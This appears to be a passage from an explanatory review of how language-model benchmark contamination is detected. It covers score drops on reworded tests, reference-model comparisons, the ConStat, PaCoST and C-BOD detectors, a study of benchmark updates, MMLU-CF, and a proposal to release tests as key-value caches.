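The address removed little of the contaminated models' advantage over their twins, except perhaps on ARC-Challenge. It also changed the result on more than a tenth of the GSM8K questions for models that had not trained on them. An auditor who compared a single model's answers with and without the address could easily mistake those changes for signs of a leak.

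Text on the same topic as the question may interfere more with memory. When the researchers put a related scenario before each RepliQA question, the difference between the contaminated model and its clean twin fell from 40.3% to 26.1%. On GSM8K it barely changed, from 26.3% to 26.2%. Such a scenario is closer to helpful context than to a GSM-NoOp clause, which contains a number the model might wrongly use. Nobody appears to have tested such clauses on both twins, so it is unknown whether a leak increases or reduces the loss on GSM-NoOp.

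## What a change in score shows about contamination

Sun and colleagues could compare each contaminated model with a clean version, but outsiders who audit a commercial model usually have no clean version to use. They often change the test instead and treat the fall in score as a measure of contamination. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, for example, Navarro Carranza (2025) gave two 7-billion-parameter models paraphrased ARC questions and interpreted their lower accuracy as a sign of memorisation or brittleness. *LastingBench* (2025) also suggests that a large drop on reworded questions may come from memorisation.

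The argument depends on four premises:

1. The changed test is as hard as the original.
2. Its official answers are still correct.
3. A clean model would get the same score on both tests.
4. Memory of the original items does not help on the changed ones.

If all four hold, the drop equals the part of the score inflation that is specific to the leaked test. It excludes the effect of practice, which should also raise scores on the changed test.

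### How the premises fail

Rewording an addition problem can change how hard it is for a model. In *Confounders in Instance Variation for the Analysis of Data Contamination*, Mehrbakhsh, Garigliotti and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B 1,000 addition problems in seven wordings. On average, it did best with "Find the sum of" and worst with "Perform an addition operation on the numerical values". They then finetuned the model on 70% of the number pairs, each in a single wording, and kept the rest as a clean control. For problems of some lengths, the model did better on unseen pairs in an easy wording than on leaked pairs in a hard one. An auditor who rewords a benchmark to test for contamination could therefore miss a leak if the new wording is easier, or wrongly flag a clean model as contaminated if it is harder.

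The official answers can also become wrong, particularly when a language model writes both the new question and its answer. In one update that Sun and colleagues examined, an MMLU item about whether two people had acted wrongly became a question about the philosophical definition of "moral wrong". The language model gave A as the answer, but a human expert chose D, so a model tested on the question would be marked wrong for agreeing with the expert.

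Even if people find two versions of a question equally easy, a clean model may not answer both correctly. If a question has five versions and the model has an independent 97% chance of answering each correctly, it will get all five right only 0.97⁵ ≈ 86% of the time. An auditor who counts only the questions a model gets right in every version should therefore expect even a clean model's score to drop.

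Ordinary average scores can also fall. In tests of eight models on three benchmarks, *The Wording Effect* (2026) found that models lost more correct answers than they gained after rephrasing. Some of those models may have trained on the benchmarks, so memorization could explain part of the loss.

A perturbed test can also make a contaminated model look clean, because memory can still help on the altered items. In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) finetuned models on GSM8K test items and then tested them on rephrased versions. They found no significant sign of inflation in models that had trained on the items for only one pass or on rephrased copies, which are the most likely kinds of leak in practice. Nearly all of these models did show inflation when the comparison used newly written questions. Among the models that the rephrased test did catch, the estimated inflation was 2.28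 times as large with new questions, so much of what they had learned still worked after the rewording. On the kiwi problem from GSM-NoOp, a memorised method would even have kept a model from being misled by the added clause.

### Comparing the drop with that of other models

A drop in score is poor evidence that a particular model is contaminated if nearly every model's score drops. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested 34 models on paraphrased benchmarks. On MMLU, 28 models did worse on the paraphrases, one did better, and the other five had original scores within the range of their scores on different paraphrases. The models' rankings stayed largely the same. Widespread contamination could cause this pattern, but so could paraphrasing that made the questions slightly harder.

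Reference models help to separate the two explanations. The auditor gives them both tests and calculates

Excess drop = (suspect's drop) − (average drop of the reference models)

Suppose the suspect model's score falls from 80% to 68%, and the reference models' average falls from 74% to 70%. The excess drop is 12 − 4 = 8 points. If the new wording is harder, or some official answers are now wrong, the reference models should lose points too, and the subtraction removes that effect.

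The auditor should next check whether chance could produce an 8-point difference. The two tests contain different versions of the same items, so the auditor should compare results item by item. The table gives invented results for 500 items, with one reference model for now.

| Model | Right on both versions | Right on original only | Right on changed only | Wrong on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 320 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
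| Reference | 325 | 45 | 25 | 105 |

Only the items in the two middle columns affect the drop. With the drop written as a fraction, its standard error for n items is

√( [ (original only + changed only) / n − drop² ] / n )

This gives a standard error of 1.9 points for the suspect model and 1.7 for the reference model. If the two models' changes are unrelated, the standard error of the excess is √(1.9² + 1.7²) ≈ 2.5 points. The excess is about three standard errors above zero, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 13 points. Treating the two versions as unrelated tests would raise the suspect's standard error from 1.9 to 2.7 points.

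That calculation covers only the choice of items. Clean models also differ in how much a rewording affects them. Suppose five reference models fall by 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7 points. Their average is 4 and their standard deviation is 2.2, so a sixth clean model should fall by about 4 points, with a standard error of

2.2 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 2.4 points

With so few reference models, an excess has to reach about 6.8 points to be significant at the usual 5% level, so 8 points is significant. If the five drops were −2, 2, 4, 6 and 10, the average would still be 4, but the excess would have to reach about 13.6 points. The auditor would then need more reference models, or a change to the test that affects clean models more evenly, because adding test items would not solve this problem.

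Simple subtraction is also accurate only if strong and weak models lose the same number of points when a test gets harder. A model at 95% will usually lose less than a model at 74%, because it gets fewer borderline questions wrong. One correction is to assume that the rewording multiplies every model's odds of a right answer by the same factor. For the reference models, the odds fall from 74:26 to 70:30, a factor of 0.82. The suspect's 68% on the changed test then corresponds to about 72% on the original, and the excess is 7.8 points instead of 8. The correction is small here because the models have similar scores.

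### ConStat, PaCoST and C-BOD

*ConStat* estimates this correction from the reference models themselves. Dekoninck and colleagues chose 20 models, added one that guesses at random, and gave all of them the original benchmark and a comparison benchmark. They ranked the scores on each benchmark separately, matched scores of equal rank, and drew a smooth curve H through the pairs. The estimated inflation is

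δ = (suspect's score on the original) − H(suspect's score on the comparison benchmark)

In their illustration, a suspect model scores 60% on the comparison benchmark, which corresponds to 37% on the original. It actually scores 72% on the original, so δ is 35 points. To measure the uncertainty in δ, they repeat the calculation many times, randomly resampling the items and the reference models each time.

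Dekoninck and colleagues tested the method on 61 finetuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Phi-2. With rephrased items, it detected 41 of the 46 models that had trained on the original questions. With new items that GPT-4 Turbo wrote in the style of the benchmark, it detected 60 of the 61 models. The best competing detector found 71%, even though the researchers had set its threshold using items they knew to be unseen. The method's estimates also agreed closely with the true leak-specific gain, which the researchers knew because they had trained each model on only half of a benchmark.

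*ConStat* then tested published models. Mistral 7B scored 39.0% on GSM8K, about 8 points more than its score on the new questions predicted. The excess was 6.6 points for Llama 3 70B on ARC-Challenge and 3.4 points for the chat version of Llama 2 70B on HellaSwag. Meta had itself reported contamination for Llama 2 on HellaSwag, which supports the last result.

*ConStat* still assumes that an uncontaminated model would lie on the same curve as the reference models. This assumption can fail, as it did when GSM8K was compared with MathQA. Phi-2 scored 36 points higher on GSM8K than the curve predicted, which Dekoninck and colleagues attribute mainly to the difference in format. GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while their version of MathQA required an immediate answer, and Phi-2's training had focused on reasoning.

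A real excess can also arise without leaked items. The top three 7-billion-parameter models on a public leaderboard each had an excess of about 9 points on GSM8K. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that their makers may have merged existing models in many ways and kept the versions with the best scores. *ConStat* counts any inflated score that doesn't generalise as contamination, so it doesn't distinguish this kind of selection from a leak. The difference should matter to an auditor who accuses a developer of training on the test, though it may not matter to a buyer.

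*PaCoST* (Zhang, Lin and Wan, 2024) compares a model's confidence, instead of its accuracy, on original and rephrased questions, and uses no reference models. Llama 2 Chat 7B rephrases every question. The model being tested answers both versions and is then asked whether each answer is correct. Its confidence is the probability it gives to "Yes". The method flags the whole benchmark as contaminated if a paired t-test finds higher confidence on the originals with p below 0.05.

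Zhang and colleagues tested *PaCoST* by finetuning two models on the answers to 1,000 biology questions from a newly released benchmark. *PaCoST* flagged those questions in the finetuned models, but it did not flag 400 other questions from the benchmark, nor did it flag the models before finetuning. Many detectors miss training on answers alone because a single letter gives them so little text to score. When Zhang and colleagues audited popular open models, they found signs of contamination in almost every model and benchmark they tested.

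That result may be too broad to be useful. The method assumes that a clean model is equally confident on both versions, but a clumsy paraphrase from a 7-billion-parameter model could slightly lower every model's confidence. If the difference in confidence has a standard deviation of 20 points, an average difference of just 0.3 points is statistically significant on MMLU because the benchmark has 14,042 questions. The controlled test supports the assumption, but only for one benchmark and a much smaller sample.

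C-BOD (Chameleon Benchmark Overfit Detector), which Cohen-Inger and colleagues introduced in 2025, returns to accuracy. It rephrases the questions and applies McNemar's test to the items whose result changed:

z = (right on original only − right on changed only) / √(right on original only + right on changed only)

Accuracy on MMLU fell by an average of 2.15% across 26 models, and the drop was significant for 20 of them. The drops tended to be larger for more accurate models. Cohen-Inger and colleagues interpret the drops as overfitting to the benchmark's wording.

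C-BOD still assumes that a clean model would score the same on both versions. In the invented example with 500 items, the suspect model has z = 60/√100 = 6.0 and the clean reference model has z = 20/√70 = 2.4. C-BOD would flag both because both values exceed the usual threshold of 1.96. The test reliably detects that a score depends on the wording, but it can't identify the cause.

### A test of 20 ways to update a benchmark

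If changing a benchmark removed the advantage a model gets from having trained on it, evaluators could keep using old benchmarks. That would save money, since GPQA's 448 questions cost more than $120,000 to write. Sun and colleagues tested whether such changes remove the advantage, using 20 kinds of change, ten models and five benchmarks.

Each model was contaminated in two ways. In the mild version, the model trained for one pass on three copies of the test items, mixed with 20,000 ordinary instruction examples. The intensive version, which used only the test items, raised scores by 1.9 to 92.9 points.

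The researchers also checked whether the contaminated models had kept their general abilities by measuring perplexity on unrelated instructions. Perplexity mostly changed little, but for Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 9.2 to 15.1 after intensive training on RepliQA. Some differences between the twins may therefore come from damage to the model's general abilities rather than from memorization.

Earlier studies had called an update successful if it brought the contaminated model's score back to the clean model's. But equal scores can hide different results. Suppose a clean model gets questions 1 and 2 right on a five-question test, and a contaminated model gets questions 4 and 5 right on the updated version. Both score 40%, although they agree only on question 3. Sun and colleagues therefore compare results question by question:

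Fidelity = share of questions on which the clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, on the original and updated tests

Contamination resistance = share of questions on which the clean and contaminated models get the same result on the updated test

A good update needs both fidelity and resistance. An unchanged test has perfect fidelity, and replacing a mathematics test with history questions might give high resistance, but neither would solve the problem. The table shows some results after intensive contamination, averaged over the ten models.

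| Change to the test | ARC-Challenge, fidelity (%) | ARC-Challenge, resistance (%) | MMLU, fidelity (%) | MMLU, resistance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 87.0 | 100.0 | 85.2 |
| Synonyms | 90.6 | 90.2 | 93.5 | 85.9 |
| French translation | 82.9 | 88.8 | 80.1 | 86.3 |
| Extra wrong options | 86.5 | 87.1 | 91.8 | 85.4 |
| MPA (six changes combined) | 71.9 | 91.2 | 68.6 | 88.9 |
| New question on recalling related facts | 76.6 | 97.6 | 65.5 | 96.5 |
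| New question on analysing the topic | 76.3 | 97.4 | 66.6 | 96.4 |

No change passed. None of the 16 changes meant to preserve the question's meaning had significantly higher resistance than the unchanged test on all five benchmarks. MPA, which adds a scenario, rewords everything, and shuffles and extends the options, improved resistance on some benchmarks but altered nearly a third of the clean models' results on MMLU. The four changes that produced new questions had significantly higher resistance on the two benchmarks where the researchers tried them, but all four had low fidelity.

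The synonym row directly tests the common argument about score drops. On MMLU, swapping words changed 6.5% of the clean models' results, although these models had not seen leaked answers. After the swap, the contaminated models still differed from their clean counterparts on 14.1% of questions, compared with 14.8% on the original test, so nearly all of the leak's effect remained.

Chinese translation is an apparent exception on RepliQA, where it had a fidelity of 96.2% and raised resistance from 59.7% to 95.9%. Its fidelity is probably high because RepliQA asks about invented facts, so the clean models could answer very few questions in any language. A model that fails both versions of nearly every question automatically has high fidelity.

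A low fidelity score can also understate the value of new questions. Two questions can test the same topic equally well even if a model gets one right and the other wrong, so an evaluator who cares only about the average score could still use the new questions after checking their answers. The problem with resistance is that the experiment had no in-domain control to separate the effect of the leaked answers from the effect of the contaminated models' extra practice with the task.

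### When damaged questions raise the score

Removing information from a question should make it harder. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a rise in score on damaged questions as a sign that fragments of the question have reactivated the model's memory of the answer.

In their March 2026 audit, Song and colleagues tested 12 models on 100 multiple-choice questions from a public benchmark that they do not name. One copy of a model, the router, passes on the question, and another copy, the worker, answers from the router's text without seeing the original. In the clean condition, a single router passes on the question as fully as it can. In the noisy condition, between one and nine routers each delete useful information, rewrite the question and add irrelevant material, and the worker receives all their versions together.

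With one noisy router, five of the 12 models scored above their clean result, and with eight noisy routers, ten of them did. Across all nine settings, models beat their clean score in 62 of 108 cases. Qwen3-Next-80B did so in every setting, by up to 7 points, and Qwen3.5-35B had the largest single gain, from 16% to 42%. With one noisy router, 112 answers across all the models changed from wrong to right and 150 from right to wrong. With nine, 180 changed from wrong to right and 116 from right to wrong.

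A hundred questions are too few for many of these comparisons. In Qwen3-Next-80B's best setting, 12 answers went from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong, so McNemar's z is 7/√17 = 1.7, which is not significant even before correcting for picking the best of nine settings. All nine settings are also compared with the same clean run. If that run scored slightly low by chance, all nine could score above it, so nine improvements out of nine are much weaker evidence than they would be if the comparisons were independent.

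Chance doesn't explain the whole change, since Llama 3.1 8B gained 21 right answers and lost only 4 with six routers. But several damaged versions can together restate the whole question. If each router independently drops 30% of the details, three versions together keep 1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97% of them. Seeing several wordings may also help the worker more than seeing a single version from the clean router, which could have summarised the question badly. Song and colleagues allow for some benefit from combining versions but assume it is small. A fairer baseline would give the worker the same number of complete versions.

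Some models seem to have scored low because they did not answer in the required format. Qwen3.5-122B scored 0% with three to seven routers and 54% with eight. Even with ten options per question, a model that guessed would get all 100 questions wrong only about once in 38,000 runs. Qwen3.5-35B also had three scores of 0%, and its clean score of 16% would be below chance on a four-option test. Its 26-point gain may therefore only mean that the scoring program could read more of its answers. These two models account for 37 of the 64 net improvements with nine routers.

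The audit included no models with known training data. Repeating it on pairs of models that differ only in whether they were trained on the test questions, or on questions written after the models were trained, would show whether the rise in scores is related to contamination.

### Benchmarks altered before release

Benchmark creators can also make their changes before anyone sees the test. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built *MMLU-CF*, a replacement for MMLU, this way. They extracted 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from more than 200 billion web documents, cleaned them, and had language models check a sample for quality. They then selected 20,000 questions, had GPT-4o rephrase them, shuffled the options and, in about half of the questions, replaced one option with "None of the other choices". Half of the questions are public. Microsoft keeps the other half private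 and tests models on them on request.

All 50 models in Zhao and colleagues' table scored lower on *MMLU-CF* than on MMLU. GPT-4o, for instance, fell from 88.0% to 73.4%. Most of that gap can't be attributed to contamination, because the new test is harder by design. The researchers selected questions around level 6 on a difficulty scale from 0 to 9, while nearly a third of MMLU is below level 4. They acknowledge that adding "None of the other choices" as an answer option also makes questions harder.

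Applying the same three changes to MMLU and to the unaltered *MMLU-CF* questions gives a better comparison. *MMLU-CF* then serves the same purpose as reference models do elsewhere.

| Model | Drop on MMLU (points) | Drop on *MMLU-CF* (points) | Excess on MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.2 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.3 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.0 | 6.7 | 2.3 |

The excess is about 2 points, far less than the 14.6-point gap between GPT-4o's two published scores. With only the rephrasing and shuffling, the excess is between 0.9 and 1.6 points. These figures may understate the effect of leaks, because the *MMLU-CF* questions also came from public websites and models can recall answers to reworded questions. This also means that the rewritten benchmark is not strictly free of contamination.

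Splitting the benchmark into public and private halves may be more useful than the rewriting. The halves match in difficulty and subject, and models currently score about the same on both. If a future model does much better on the public half, neither harder wording nor wrong answers can easily explain the gap, because the creators prepared both halves the same way. The gap would measure only the gain specific to the leaked questions, since practice on the public questions should also help on the private ones.

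*CapBencher* leaves its questions readable and publishes one of the correct answers to each, chosen at random. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, presented at ICML 2026, proposes hiding the text altogether. It calls a dataset contamination-resistant if models can still answer its questions but do not improve through ordinary training on the released data.

For images, researchers can add noise that people don't notice but that disrupts a model's learning. The proposal gives two reasons why this fails for text. Text consists of separate words and characters, so researchers can't change it imperceptibly, as they can a pixel's colour. Language models are also good at recovering meaning from noisy text, and a developer can remove the noise but keep the question by paraphrasing the data or translating it into another language and back.

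The proposed solution uses the numbers a model computes while reading a question. Each layer stores a set of numbers for every token, and the model uses these stored numbers, called the key-value cache, as it writes its answer. The benchmark's creator would publish this cache, one more set of numbers for the last token, and the official answer in plain text. A model can continue from the cache and answer the question. Ordinary pretraining can't use the cache, because pretraining predicts the tokens of a text and the release contains no question text.

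A cache from one model doesn't work in another, so evaluators would have to convert it with a mathematical mapping between the two models. The proposal relies on earlier work in which researchers joined parts of different networks with little loss, but it reports no experiment with a converted benchmark. Storage seems manageable, since a cache of 100,000 tokens takes about 350 megabytes after heavy compression, compared with 50 gigabytes uncompressed.

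Keeping the question secret is harder. Researchers have reconstructed input text from caches, although their attacks work much less well on the attention design that many newer models use. Anyone who can continue from the cache may find it easier to ask the model to repeat the question, since a model that can answer the question can probably also write it out. The method would therefore protect a benchmark better against careless web scraping than against a developer who wants the questions.

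Evaluators would also need to know that a converted cache gives the same results as the plain question. The proposal suggests checking this by scoring models on both forms of existing benchmarks. Comparing average scores would not be enough, because the conversion could make some correct answers wrong and some wrong answers correct without changing the average.
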